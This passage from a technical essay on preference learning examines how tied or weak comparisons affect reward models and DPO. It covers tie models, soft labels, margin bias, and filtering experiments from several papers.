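and since 1/(1 + e^(d+α)) is σ(−d − α), and likewise for the other factor, it is the DPO-RK loss from the table in another form. TODO and DPO-RK differ in the value of α and in the experiments, so results for one are evidence about the other.

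Guo and colleagues reinterpret α as noise in the rewards, which might come from inconsistent annotators or an unreliable AI judge, whereas Rao and Kupper treated it as the limit of a judge's perception. Guo and colleagues suggest that allowing for noise helps TODO even on data without ties. On such data, though, TODO is DPO with a fixed offset, which strengthens the training signal from wrong labels as well as right ones. If TODO does help there, the reason may be something other than filtering noise.

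*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* calls the Rao-Kupper model the Bradley-Terry model with ties (BTT) and writes the tie parameter as θ. The paper's DPO version of the model, TDPO, has the same loss as DPO-RK.

### Choosing the tie parameter

All three papers fixed the parameter before training, and their values imply very different judges.

| Work | Name of the model | Value of ν | Threshold α | Tie rate for equal responses |
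|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Rao-Kupper | 3 | 1.10 | 50% |
| Guo and colleagues | TOBT | 1.65 | 0.50 | 24% |
| *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* | BTT | 5 | 1.61 | 67% |

None of these values came from counting how often judges call equal responses a tie. Chen and colleagues assumed 50 per cent was plausible, found that it worked well and did not tune it, though they expect that tuning would improve the results. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* tried 2, 5 and 10 in a related method that trains on data without ties. It kept 5, which gave the best test accuracy with a small model (60.4 per cent, against 59.6 for 10), and also used it in its experiments with tied pairs.

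Guo and colleagues wanted the loss at the start of training to be at most 1.0 on clear pairs, so that it stayed near that of ordinary DPO, and at most 1.5 on tied pairs. When every margin is zero, the first limit requires α to be below 0.54 and the second requires it to be above 0.45. They set α to 0.5. These limits keep the two losses in balance, but they are not based on the judges' decisions.

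The share of ties in the data can rule out some values of the tie parameter. In both models ties are most likely when the margin is zero, so the predicted share of ties can't exceed the tie rate for equally good responses. Guo and colleagues counted ties in 29.4 per cent of a published set of Chatbot Arena conversations. For the Rao-Kupper model to reproduce that share, ν would have to be at least 1.83, even if the two responses in every pair were equally good. With their value of 1.65, the model cannot predict more than 24 per cent.

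Setting ν too high makes the learned margins too wide, and setting it too low makes them too narrow. A high ν means that judges often call a tie even when they can see some difference, so a tie is weak evidence that the responses are equal and a win is stronger evidence that they are not. For the pair on which one judge prefers A and the other calls a tie, the best-fitting margin was 1.27 with ν = 3. It would be 0.77 with ν = 1.22, where equal responses tie 10 per cent of the time, and 2.22 with ν = 9, where they tie 80 per cent of the time. As ν approaches 1, a tied pair's pull towards zero becomes the same as in ordinary DPO with the pair included twice, once in each order.

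Changing ν affects the order of the responses less than it affects the width of the margins. Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with five values of α on four datasets. Two of the datasets came from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses scored by GPT-4, and two from human votes in Chatbot Arena. Accuracy on each dataset varied by about one percentage point or less across α values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. When α is 0.1, the Rao-Kupper model gives a tie a probability of at most 5 per cent. Mistral-7B trained with this value still reached 78.5 per cent accuracy on the Arena dataset in which 17 per cent of the training pairs were ties, slightly higher than with 0.5. The paper lists 0.5 as the setting for its comparison of TODO with other methods, but the results in that comparison match those for 0.1.

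At larger values of α, training sometimes diverged. This happened on the UltraFeedback data without ties at α = 0.8, and on three of the four datasets at α = 1.2. On the fourth, accuracy fell from 76.9 per cent at α = 0.5 to 75.3 per cent at α = 1.2. Part of that drop may come from the accuracy measure, which counted a pair as correct only if a win for the better response was the most likely of the three outcomes. A tie can be the most likely outcome only when ν is above 2, or α above 0.69. At α = 1.2 the model predicts a tie for any margin below 1.0, so a correctly ordered pair with a smaller margin counts as an error. But the model's answers also got worse. Its score on MT Bench, a set of open-ended questions judged by GPT-4o, fell from 5.91 to 5.41.

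Guo and colleagues attribute the failures to vanishing gradients, but that doesn't fit their formula for the push on a clear pair, σ(α − d), which grows with α. The small value of β is a more likely cause. The push on a clear pair stays above one half until the margin reaches α, and the margin is β times the change in the log ratio of the two responses' probabilities. Guo and colleagues used β = 0.01, so reaching a margin of 0.8 requires that log ratio to change by 80. Chen and colleagues used a larger threshold, 1.10, and reported no such failure. With β = 0.1, reaching that threshold requires a change of only 11, and they mostly used even larger values of β. If this explanation is right, developers should choose the tie parameter and β together.

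A developer could instead learn ν from the data during training, along with the rewards. The DPO-RK loss would then need its log(ν² − 1) term, which has no effect while ν is fixed. Without that term, lowering ν would always reduce the loss, and the estimate would fall to 1, where the model gives ties zero probability. The estimate would also be only as accurate as the tie labels. If the developer chooses the share of ties in the training set, as Guo and colleagues did with their UltraFeedback sets of 0, 10, 20 and 30 per cent ties, the fitted ν will partly reflect that choice.

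## What do dropping, forcing and balancing ties do to the learned reward?

Developers who keep the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss can drop tied pairs, treat forced choices as clear preferences, or split the tied labels evenly between the two responses. The model learns different reward margins in each case, and more data does not remove the difference.

### The loss with balanced labels

Write m for the current margin between two tied responses, A and B. The loss is −log σ(m) if the label names A as the winner, and −log σ(−m) if it names B. Balanced labels give the two equal weight, so the loss on the pair is

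L(m) = −½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)].

A soft label of 0.5 leads to the same formula. If t is the target probability that A wins, the usual cross-entropy loss is −t log σ(m) − (1 − t) log σ(−m), which equals L(m) when t = 0.5.

The slope of L(m) is half the difference between σ(m) and σ(−m), which simplifies to

slope = ½ tanh(m/2).

The loss has a single minimum of 0.69 at m = 0, because tanh is zero only at zero. Training therefore moves the margin towards zero from either side. The slope's magnitude is 0.23 at a margin of 1, 0.38 at 2 and 0.48 at 4, and it never exceeds one half because tanh stays between −1 and 1.

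As Moya and colleagues point out, a tied pair that the model already scores equally has no effect on training, because the slope of the loss is zero at a margin of zero. In DPO every tied pair starts this way, and it begins to have an effect only after training on other pairs has moved its margin. For example, if training on clear pairs makes the policy favour long responses, the margin between a long and a short response of equal quality drifts away from zero, and training on the tied pair moves it back towards zero.

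### One random label or both orders

If the developer instead draws the winner at random, the average push is the same, but each individual push is 0.5 above or below it, because the two possible pushes differ by exactly 1 at every margin. At a margin of 1, the pair pushes the margin up by 0.27 if the draw favours A and down by 0.73 if it favours B. These average to the 0.23 pull towards zero, but half of all draws push the margin further from zero.

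Much of this noise cancels over many pairs. If 100 tied pairs each contain a long and a short response, and the labels are independent, the noise in the average push for or against length falls from 0.5 for a single pair to 0.05. Noise specific to one pair does not cancel. If a developer draws the label once and then trains for several passes over the data, a flexible model can memorise it, and the loss for that label keeps falling as the margin widens. Drawing a new label on each pass avoids this.

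Two-way labels remove the randomness but turn one pair into two training examples, so a tied pair counts twice as much as a clear one unless the developer halves its weight. If the two copies land in different batches, the first moves the margin and the second moves it back. A soft label gives the exact average of the two orders' gradients from a single example, if the training code accepts fractional targets. Moya and colleagues use the loss averaged over both orders in their theory, but they train on one order drawn at random for each tied pair.

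Liu and colleagues argue more generally for soft labels. They prove that the expected loss is the same for all labelling schemes whose labels are right on average. They also prove that a scheme with intermediate labels such as 0.5 never has a higher Rademacher complexity than one with only 0 and 1. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. A lower value tightens the theoretical limit on the gap between training error and error on new data, which makes better generalisation more plausible but does not guarantee a more accurate reward model.

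### Where the 0.5 label came from

In the chess rating system that Arpad Elo proposed in the late 1950s, a player's rating changes after each game by a constant times (score − expected score), where the score is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The slope of the soft-label loss is σ(m) − t, so Elo's update is a gradient step on that loss, with the score as the target t.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking people to compare pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. A judge could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or report being unable to compare them. Equally good clips got a target of 0.5 each, the same value ties get in Elo's system, to which the researchers compared their reward model. Pairs that judges couldn't compare were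 left out of the training data, whereas a single tie option would have mixed them with pairs judged equally good. In some experiments a program replaced the human judges and reported a tie whenever two clips earned the same game reward, which was common in games that rarely award points. Christiano and colleagues note in a footnote that such ties are informative as long as they are not too common.

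*Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the existing practice as recording "left", "right" or "equal" as one of the values 0, 0.5 and 1. It proposes letting people enter any number between 0 and 1 to show how strong their preference is.

The 0.5 label had reached language models by the time of *WebGPT*, in which Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions using a web browser. They collected about 21,500 comparisons in which people rated one answer better, worse or equally good overall, and trained their final reward models on about 16,000 of them, with ties labelled 0.5. They also counted each tie as half a preference when evaluating the system, so their finding that people preferred its answers to those of human demonstrators 56 per cent of the time includes half of the ties as well as outright wins.

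### What Bradley-Terry recovers from unlimited data

Suppose that A is better than B by a true margin of 1, and that a very large number of judges compare them. A Bradley-Terry model with enough data matches the labels exactly, so the margin it learns is

log (share of labels for A / share of labels for B).

If the judges follow the Rao-Kupper model with ν = 3, 47.5 per cent choose A, 10.9 per cent choose B and 41.5 per cent call a tie. Dropping the ties gives a learned margin of log(0.475/0.109) = 1.47, which is too large because judges who favour B are more likely to call a tie than those who favour A. Giving each tie a random winner adds 20.8 percentage points to each side, so the labels split 68.3 to 31.7 and the learned margin is log(0.683/0.317) = 0.77.

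If they follow the Davidson model with ν = 1, the shares are 38.7 per cent for A, 14.3 for B and 47.0 for a tie. The ratio of wins in this model is e^d by construction, so dropping the ties gives exactly 1. With random winners, A's share of the labels is

σ(d/2)² + σ(d/2)σ(−d/2) = σ(d/2),

because σ(d/2) and σ(−d/2) sum to one. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these labels learns d/2, which here is 0.5.

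The same calculations at larger margins give the table below. Soft labels and two-way labels lead to the same margins as random winners.

| True margin | Rao-Kupper judges, ties dropped | Rao-Kupper judges, random winners | Davidson judges, ties dropped | Davidson judges, random winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.47 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2.80 | 1.61 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 5.05 | 3.51 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

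When two responses are close in quality, the effect on the learned reward margin under a given judge model depends only on t, the rate at which equally good responses tie. If judges follow the Rao-Kupper model, dropping ties multiplies a small margin by 1 + t, and picking a random winner for each tie multiplies it by 1 − t². If they follow the Davidson model, dropping ties leaves the margin unchanged, and picking random winners multiplies it by 1 − t.

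The exact halving in the last column also appears in chess ratings. In *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019) found that Elo's half-point for a draw implies draw rates that fit the Davidson model with ν = 1, where the difference in ratings is half the Davidson margin.

The result also applies to DPO-D, the Davidson version of DPO. At ν = 1, the value Chen and colleagues used, DPO-D differs from DPO with soft labels only in scale. Its loss on a clear pair simplifies to −2 log σ(d/2), and its loss on a tied pair is twice the balanced-label loss at d/2, minus a constant. Because the margin is proportional to β, DPO-D with β = 0.2 has the same minimum as ordinary DPO with soft labels and β = 0.1.

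Whether 1 or 0.5 is the better answer for Davidson judges depends partly on what the reward should measure. Edwards (2025), in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, compares two chess matches that both end 48 to 24. One has 48 wins, 24 losses and no draws, and the other has 32 wins, 8 losses and 32 draws. Under the Davidson model, the first player is twice as strong as the second in the match without draws and four times as strong in the other, which gives margins of 0.69 and 1.39. Counting each draw as half a win gives 0.69 for both. Edwards, following an objection by the statistician H. A. David, finds it natural to take many draws as a sign of similar strength, and argues for estimating the strengths first and the tendency to draw afterwards.

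If labels are right on average, as Liu and colleagues assume, a tie should always count as half a vote for each response. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators say response A is better than response B and 40 per cent say the two are the same. Splitting the ties gives A a soft label of 0.8, which produces the right reward margin of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Dropping the ties would leave only votes for A, and the learned margin would grow without limit.

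The calculations so far assume many judgments of each pair, but real datasets often have only one, and the assumption hides another drawback of dropping ties. If every judge calls "3" and "7" equally good, dropping the pair leaves the margin between them to depend on what the model has learned from other pairs, whereas a 0.5 label would pull that margin to zero.

### The bias theorem and its correction

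*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* turns the calculation for Rao-Kupper judges and random winners into a theorem. It assumes that judges who see a tie but must name a winner pick either response with equal probability. A's share of the labels is then its chance of winning plus half the chance of a tie. Putting the Rao-Kupper formulas into the log ratio and simplifying gives the learned margin

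d_learned = d + log [(2ν + (1 + ν²)e^(−d)) / (1 + ν² + 2νe^(−d))].

The second term is the bias. It always has the opposite sign to d, so the learned margin is too small but never changes sign. As d grows, e^(−d) vanishes and the bias approaches its limit, whose size is

log [(1 + ν²) / (2ν)].

The limit is 0.22 for ν = 2, 0.51 for ν = 3, 0.96 for ν = 5 and 1.62 for ν = 10. With ν = 5, the value used in most of the paper's experiments, a true margin of 1 shrinks to 0.58.

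This limit depends on the Rao-Kupper model. If judges instead follow the Davidson model with ν = 1, assigning tied pairs a random winner makes the learned margin half the true margin, however large the true margin is, so the bias has no upper limit.

The paper argues that the bias matters in practice because it can be large relative to the estimated margins of most HH-RLHF pairs. But those estimates came from Bradley-Terry reward models, so if the theorem applies to HH-RLHF, the bias has already shrunk them. The range that covers most pairs ends at a learned margin of 2.94, which corresponds to a true margin of about 3.85 when ν = 5.

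In a simulation with known rewards, the paper labelled pairs according to the Rao-Kupper model and compared two reward models. One used the Rao-Kupper loss with ties marked, and the other used the ordinary loss with a random winner for each tie. The ordinary model's margins were further from the true ones than the other model's, by an average of 0.021 for ν = 2, 0.024 for ν = 5 and 0.035 for ν = 10. This larger error agrees with the theorem, but the differences are much smaller than the limits of 0.22, 0.96 and 1.62. The true rewards may have been close together, which would keep the bias small, or the networks may have been too poorly fitted for the choice of loss to matter much.

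For datasets that contain only forced choices, the paper proposes a correction. At each training step, the algorithm

1. takes the model's current margin, m;
2. treats m as a shrunken margin and solves the bias formula for the true margin d that would produce it;
3. subtracts the bias at d from m, and uses the result in the ordinary loss.

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* prints the last step with a minus sign, and with that sign the method does not recover the true margin. Since m equals d plus the bias, subtracting the bias leaves d, so training stops when d matches the labels. With ν = 3 and a true margin of 1, the labels correspond to a margin of 0.77, so training stops at d = 0.77. The model's own margin m is then 0.77 shrunk to 0.58, so the correction applies the shrinkage a second time instead of undoing it. With a plus sign, m would settle at about 1.07, which is close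 to the true margin but not exact.

An exact correction is simpler because there is no equation to solve. The developer treats m as the true margin, adds the bias at m, and puts the sum into the loss. The sum matches the labels when m = 1. Alternatively, the developer can train an ordinary reward model and then convert its margins with the bias formula. Either way, the developer has to guess ν, because a 68 to 32 split between A and B fits a margin of 0.77 with no ties as well as it fits a margin of 1 with ν = 3.

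### Does the order of the responses change?

Dropping ties or choosing their winners at random does not change which response in a pair scores higher, because in both models A gets more than half of the labels exactly when its true reward is higher. With unlimited data, every treatment in the table would therefore give the same pairwise accuracy. If correcting the margins improves accuracy, the gain must have another cause, such as how the altered loss behaves on limited data.

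The policy does change, because it depends on the size of the margin relative to β. For a true margin of 1 and β = 0.5, the ideal policy multiplies the reference policy's ratio of A's probability to B's by 7.4. Learned margins of 1.47, 0.77 and 0.5 change that factor to 18.9, 4.6 and 2.7, respectively. Developers can compensate for a uniform rescaling of the rewards by adjusting β, since halving every reward is equivalent to doubling β. For the same reason, comparing two treatments of ties at a single β partly measures how far each policy has moved from the reference policy.

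Adjusting β cannot fully undo a change in reward margins that isn't proportional. For example, if three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, judges follow the Rao-Kupper model with ν = 3, and ties are assigned random winners, then the learned margin should be 0.77 between neighboring responses and 1.61 between the first and third. But a reward model gives each response one number, so the two smaller margins must add up to the large one, and they add up to 1.54 instead of 1.61. No reward function fits all three pairs, although the bias theorem assumes that one does. The error here is small, since the best compromise has margins of about 0.79 between neighbors and 1.58 between the first and third.

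Picking random winners for ties distorts the learned rewards enough to reverse the order of two nearly equal responses when judges never compare them directly. Suppose A, B, C and D have true rewards of 2, 2.05, 1 and 0, and judges compare A with D, B with C, and C with D. With random winners, the model learns that A is 1.61 above D, B is 0.81 above C, and C is 0.77 above D. That puts B only 1.58 above D, so the model ranks A above B even though B is slightly better. Edwards notes that in chess, the Davidson model ranks players by their scores, counting a draw as half a win, when every pair plays equally often. Preference datasets don't meet that condition, since many responses appear in only one pair.

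If judges follow the Davidson model, dropping ties at any ν, or picking tie winners at random when ν = 1, multiplies all margins by the same factor, so these inconsistencies do not arise.

### When judges do not break ties at random

The bias theorem depends most on how judges choose when they have no tie option. A Rao-Kupper judge who calls a tie still perceives a small difference in one direction. If forced to choose, the judge could follow that difference, and would then pick A with probability σ(d), as in the Bradley-Terry model. Forced choice would then cause no bias. For a true margin of 1, the judge would pick A 73 per cent of the time, and the learned margin would be 1. HelpSteer2-Preference left out the tie option in the hope of something like this. If some judges follow the difference they perceive and others guess, the learned margin for that same true margin lies between 0.77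 and 1.

Judges forced to break a tie may instead choose by a spurious feature such as length. Suppose two responses are equally good, half of the judges see a tie (ν = 3), and 70 per cent of those judges pick the longer response when forced. The longer response then gets 60 per cent of all labels, with 25 per cent coming from judges who perceived it as better and 35 per cent from the ties. This produces a learned margin of 0.41, although the true margin is zero.

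Breaking ties in favour of the longer response can reverse the order of two responses even when judges compare them directly. Under the same assumptions, a shorter response must be better by a true margin of about 0.51 to get half of the labels. If its margin is smaller, the reward model learns to prefer the longer, worse response, and more labels of the same kind only make this result more certain. If judges could have recorded ties, labelling those votes 0.5 would have given the longer response no advantage from them. Once the dataset contains only the forced winners, correcting for shrinkage cannot fix the problem, because the correction widens the unwarranted margin in favour of length along with all the others.

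## Does removing tied and weak pairs make a better reward model?

A dataset that contains only forced choices doesn't record which pairs were ties, but developers can estimate which preferences are weakest and remove those pairs before training. In experiments with three language models, removing them improved the policy trained afterwards but hardly changed how often the reward model picked the labelled winner.

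### How developers filter pairs

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta dropped pairs with the two weakest of its four grades of preference when training both the reward model and DPO. The reward model learned from all the remaining pairs collected so far, while DPO used only the latest batches, whose responses were closer to what the current policy would write. Annotators also edited some of the winning responses to improve them, which gave those prompts three ranked responses instead of two. The paper doesn't compare this filtering with training on every pair, so it doesn't show that filtering helps.

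NVIDIA's researchers also left out the zeros when they trained reward models on HelpSteer3-Preference in 2025.

Developers who generate their own pairs can avoid weak ones from the start. For Qwen2 (2024), Alibaba sampled several responses to a prompt and paired the ones that a reward model scored highest and lowest. But the widest gap is not always the best. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) compared 21 ways of pairing high-scoring and low-scoring responses for DPO, and found that the losing response should score about two standard deviations below the average for its prompt. If scores follow a normal distribution, as the paper assumes, the lowest of 30 samples falls at about that point, but the lowest of 100 is about 2.5 standard deviations below average. Choosing pairs by score also requires a strong reward model to begin with.

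### What weak, middling and strong pairs teach

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, estimated the strength of every preference in HH-RLHF. They trained ten reward models on the same data in different orders. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the preferred response's score and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning the models on average scored the rejected response higher even after training on the label.

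To check this measure, the researchers had GPT-4 label a separate set of pairs, which they sorted by strength into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16 per cent of pairs in the group with the lowest strength, 54 per cent of pairs with strength near zero, and 96 per cent of pairs in the group with the highest strength.

They then divided the training pairs into ten equal groups by strength and trained a new reward model on each group alone.

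| Training pairs, weakest first | Average margin | Accuracy on the validation set |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | Below zero | Worse than guessing |
| 20–40% | Around zero | About 50% |
| 40–100% | Above zero | Well above guessing |

Training on the strongest tenth of pairs did not produce the best model. Training loss fell quickly towards zero while validation loss rose, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the model learning surface patterns. One very strong pair, with an average margin of 9.16, shows how this could happen. The user asks for a singer's home address, and one response refuses while the other gives an address. A model can rank many such pairs correctly by rewarding every refusal.

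The weakest pairs seem to be mostly mislabelled rather than tied. In one, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test, and the response labelled as better is "That's a tough one", while the other gives a paragraph of sensible advice. When the researchers swapped the labels in the bottom 20 per cent and trained on those pairs again, accuracy improved markedly, which should not happen if the pairs were tied and their labels arbitrary.

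Pairs with a strength near zero are better candidates for ties. A reward model trained only on these pairs learned almost nothing, which is a reason to doubt their labels but doesn't show that ties are useless. A model trained only on correctly labelled ties would also learn almost nothing, because it could satisfy every label by giving all responses the same reward. Any benefit from ties would have to come from combining them with clear pairs.

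In the full training runs, Wang and colleagues mostly corrected doubtful labels instead of removing pairs. One version swapped the labels of the weakest tenth of pairs. Another softened the labels of pairs with negative strength and added a margin term to the loss. Ordinary training reached higher accuracy on the original validation labels, but the corrected versions did better overall once the researchers included validation labels from GPT-4. They attribute the ordinary model's advantage to fitting errors in the original labels.

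The reward models then guided policy training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. GPT-4 compared the resulting policies with one trained on the ordinary reward model, using 100 harmful prompts and 100 ordinary requests for help. On the harmful prompts, the policy whose reward model used softened labels and a margin won 69 per cent of comparisons and lost 7 per cent. On the ordinary requests, it won 24 per cent and lost 16 per cent, with the rest tied. These results are good evidence for finding and correcting wrong labels, but provide little evidence about whether to drop ties.

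### The preference-difference filter

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, test removal directly and offer a theoretical reason for it. Suppose that a share p of judges would choose the recorded winner of a pair. With many labels, the loss at margin d would be

expected loss = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d).

With a single label, the loss is −log σ(d). Because log σ(d) − log σ(−d) equals d, the two losses differ by (1 − p)d. Squaring this difference and averaging it over the dataset gives a mean squared error, which the paper writes as

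MSE = [Var(p) + (1 − average p)²] × average of d².

The first factor is smaller when judges agree more on average and when their agreement varies less between pairs. Lin and colleagues conclude that developers should keep pairs with large and consistent margins. Collecting more labels per pair would also reduce the error, but they calculate that estimating p to within ten percentage points with 95 per cent confidence takes up to 97 labels per pair.

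The formula multiplies two averages, which is valid only if (1 − p)² and d² are uncorrelated. But the paper also sets p = σ(d), so they are closely related. Without averaging the two terms separately, the squared error for one pair is [σ(−d) × d]². This is zero at a margin of zero, peaks at 0.078 at a margin of about 1.28, and falls to 0.005 at a margin of 4. By this measure, tied pairs are as harmless as the clearest ones, because at a margin of zero the loss is 0.69 whichever response is labeled as preferred.

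A better argument for the same conclusion compares the slopes of the losses, since training uses these to change the margin. The slope is σ(d) − p for the expected loss and σ(d) − 1 for the single-label loss, so they differ by 1 − p. This difference is largest for ties, and the average of its square is the first factor in the paper's formula.

To apply the filter, Lin and colleagues train an initial reward model on all the pairs, rank the pairs by the absolute size of their margins, and train a second reward model on the top 40 to 90 per cent. The filter ignores the sign of the margin, so it removes pairs with margins near zero but keeps pairs on which the initial model strongly disagrees with the label. In the ten-model study, however, the most harmful pairs had clearly negative margins.

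They tested it on HH-RLHF with OpenLLaMA 3B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and used the reward models to train policies with PPO. They also filtered pairs for DPO, using margins from an initial DPO model. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's responses to the winning responses in the test set. For each method, it gives the best result across subset sizes.

| Policy | Before preference training | All pairs | Best random subset | Best filtered subset |
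|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 44.1% | 64.8% | 61.5% (70% of pairs) | 69.9% (40% of pairs) |
| Llama 2 7B | 53.1% | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 47.1% | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |
| Llama 2 7B with DPO | 53.1% | 66.8% | 62.2% (90%) | 73.6% (60%) |

Training on the filtered pairs beat training on all the pairs by 5 to 11 percentage points. Choosing the best of several subset sizes inflates the filtered results, and probably explains how a random 60 per cent of the pairs could beat the full dataset for Mistral. However, the random subsets had the same advantage, and the filtered ones still beat them by 6 to 11 points. Each PPO win rate has a standard error of about two points from chance alone, so the gain for OpenLLaMA over the full dataset is the least certain.

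All the reward models picked the labelled winner about equally often, but those trained on filtered data had a higher "calibrated accuracy", which is the average of σ(d) over the test pairs. That average can rise just because the margins widen. Wider margins act like a smaller β, so part of the improvement may come from the policy moving further from the reference policy.

### The case for keeping weak pairs

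The main objection to filtering is that it discards labels that developers may have paid people to produce, 40 to 60 per cent of them at the best settings in the table. Some of those labels would be useful after correction, as the swapped labels in HH-RLHF were. A reward model may also need training on pairs with small differences. Llama 3's developers used a reward model to choose the best of 10 to 30 responses from a single model, and many of those responses would be close in quality.

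On the other hand, weak pairs may add little useful training signal. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta's earlier helpfulness reward model was 80.7 per cent accurate on "significantly better" pairs, 67.5 on "better", 60.9 on "slightly better" and 54.7 on "negligibly better" or "unsure". Some of this decline comes from the labels rather than the model, since no model can reliably predict a choice that annotators make almost at random. Meta's researchers considered accuracy on the more distinct pairs the most important for improving the policy.

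When responses to the same prompt are similar, comparing responses to different prompts can sometimes produce a better reward model. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) used a strong reward model as the annotator and collected 40,000 comparisons. When the two responses to each prompt were similar, the resulting reward models often failed to pick out better responses. Comparing responses to different prompts improved the results significantly. People may find such comparisons harder than a reward model does, such as judging a good poem against a good answer about prime numbers. The method also does not transfer directly to DPO, because the normalizing term Z cancels only when both responses answer the same prompt.

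### Asking for a smaller margin

Another option is to keep every pair but ask for a wider margin where the preference is stronger. Llama 2's developers did this by subtracting a number m from the reward margin in the loss:

loss = −log σ(d − m).

Meta made the margin m large for pairs of distinct responses and small for similar ones. In Lambert's example, m is the difference between two quality scores, so responses scored 5 and 2 get m = 3. Meta found that the margin improved the helpfulness reward model, mainly on pairs that were already easier to separate. It removed the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank as the data grew.

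This loss gives clear pairs more weight than ordinary training does, but it does not give weak pairs less. It pushes the margin d up with strength σ(m − d). At d = 0, that strength is 0.95 for a clear pair with m = 3 and 0.5, the same as in ordinary training, for a weak pair with m = 0. The loss therefore does not train the model to give nearly equal responses similar rewards, and if the recorded winner of a weak pair is wrong, it still widens the margin in the wrong direction.

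Later methods estimate m automatically. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) bases it on the reward model's confidence, to avoid penalising the model too heavily over small differences in quality. Wang and colleagues used the average margin from their ten reward models. Adding this margin helped slightly when they trained only on HH-RLHF pairs between the 30th and 40th percentiles of strength, while softening the labels had almost no effect.

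*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) gets the margin from a different kind of annotation. The judge sees two preference pairs and decides which preference is stronger. For example, the preference for a poem that follows the first-letter rule over one that breaks it is stronger than the preference between two good summaries. Training then uses the loss −log σ(d_strong − d_weak), where d_strong and d_weak are the model's current margins on the stronger and weaker pairs. The loss treats d_weak as a fixed number, since the model could otherwise reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference. The method also limits d_weak to a set range to keep training stable.

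They tested the method in DPO with Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback, using the dataset's quality scores to decide which preferences were stronger. In the "equal" version, every preference served as the stronger one equally often, while the "random" version paired preferences at random. They used UltraRM, a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, to compare the policies' responses with those from ordinary DPO.

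| Training method | Accuracy on test pairs | Win rate against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | – |
| Same m = 1 for every pair | 71.2% | 54.9% |
| m from the quality scores | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| No m, stronger pairs weighted more | 72.1% | 53.7% |
| Preference comparisons, equal | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| Preference comparisons, random | 71.1% | 62.4% |

The equal version classified many more weak pairs correctly than the random version, but it did worse on strong pairs and produced a weaker policy. Chittepu and colleagues suspect that the equal version overfitted noisy weak preferences.

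The random version is itself close to a filter. It used two comparisons for every preference in the dataset, so each preference appeared in four comparisons on average, but the loss trains directly only on the stronger preference in each comparison. A preference in the weakest tenth would be the stronger one about 0.2 times on average, compared with about 3.8 times for one in the strongest tenth, so weak preferences mostly set the margin for others.

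The random version's lead over the version with margins taken from the quality scores is small in this test, and their uncertainty ranges overlap. The lead was larger, at 62.2 per cent against 56.9, when GPT-4.1-mini compared the preferences and all the models trained on only 5,000 pairs. UltraRM agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on only 69 per cent of the prompts in a separate check, so these win rates are an imperfect measure of quality. But the random version also came first in both tests on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with its own AI judge.

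### Do these results apply to ties?

Filtering removes both a pair and its possibly wrong label, so these experiments don't show which of the two removals helped. The comparison of slopes suggests that the label is the problem. If judges would split evenly, p is 0.5, and a soft label of 0.5 gives exactly the expected loss. Using that soft label eliminates the error that justifies removing the pair, and the pair still teaches the model that the two responses are equally good.

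None of these studies trained a reward model on pairs labelled as ties. Lin and colleagues either kept a pair with its recorded winner or removed it. Wang and colleagues used soft labels, but where they report the strength, the target for the labelled winner was 0.95 or 0.8, which still favours one response. Chittepu and colleagues discarded a comparison when GPT-4.1-mini judged the two preferences equally strong.

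The filters also remove many pairs that are not ties. To test their measure, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 training pairs twelve times each. Among the fifth of pairs with the smallest margins, nearly 40 per cent had splits ranging from 6–6 to 9–3, while at least ten of the twelve verdicts agreed on the rest. Many of the pairs with consistent verdicts probably have a better response that the initial reward model failed to identify, though GPT-4 may be consistent without being right.

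A direct test would use pairs that people had marked as ties. Developers would train one reward model on clear pairs alone, a second on the clear pairs plus the ties with arbitrary winners, and a third on the clear pairs plus the ties with balanced labels. Comparing the first two models would show how much the arbitrary winners hurt performance, and comparing the first and third would show whether the ties are worth keeping.

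## Does mixing in tied pairs make a better reward model?

Developers can drop the ties in a dataset, give them arbitrary winners or label them 0.5. Liu and colleagues ran two experiments that together allow a rough comparison of all three methods. They conclude in the final version of their paper, published in 2025, that a certain proportion of ties improves a reward model. Their results suggest that this depends on whether the ties are added to the clear pairs or replace them.

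### Why graded labels are less noisy

Liu and colleagues assume that the labels for a pair average to the share of people who prefer response A, whatever scale the annotators use. With a finer scale, individual labels vary less around that average. The table shows the standard deviation of a single label when annotators use only the scale values just above and below the true share.

| Share who prefer A | Labels 0, 1 | Labels 0, 0.5, 1 | Labels 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1 |
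|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

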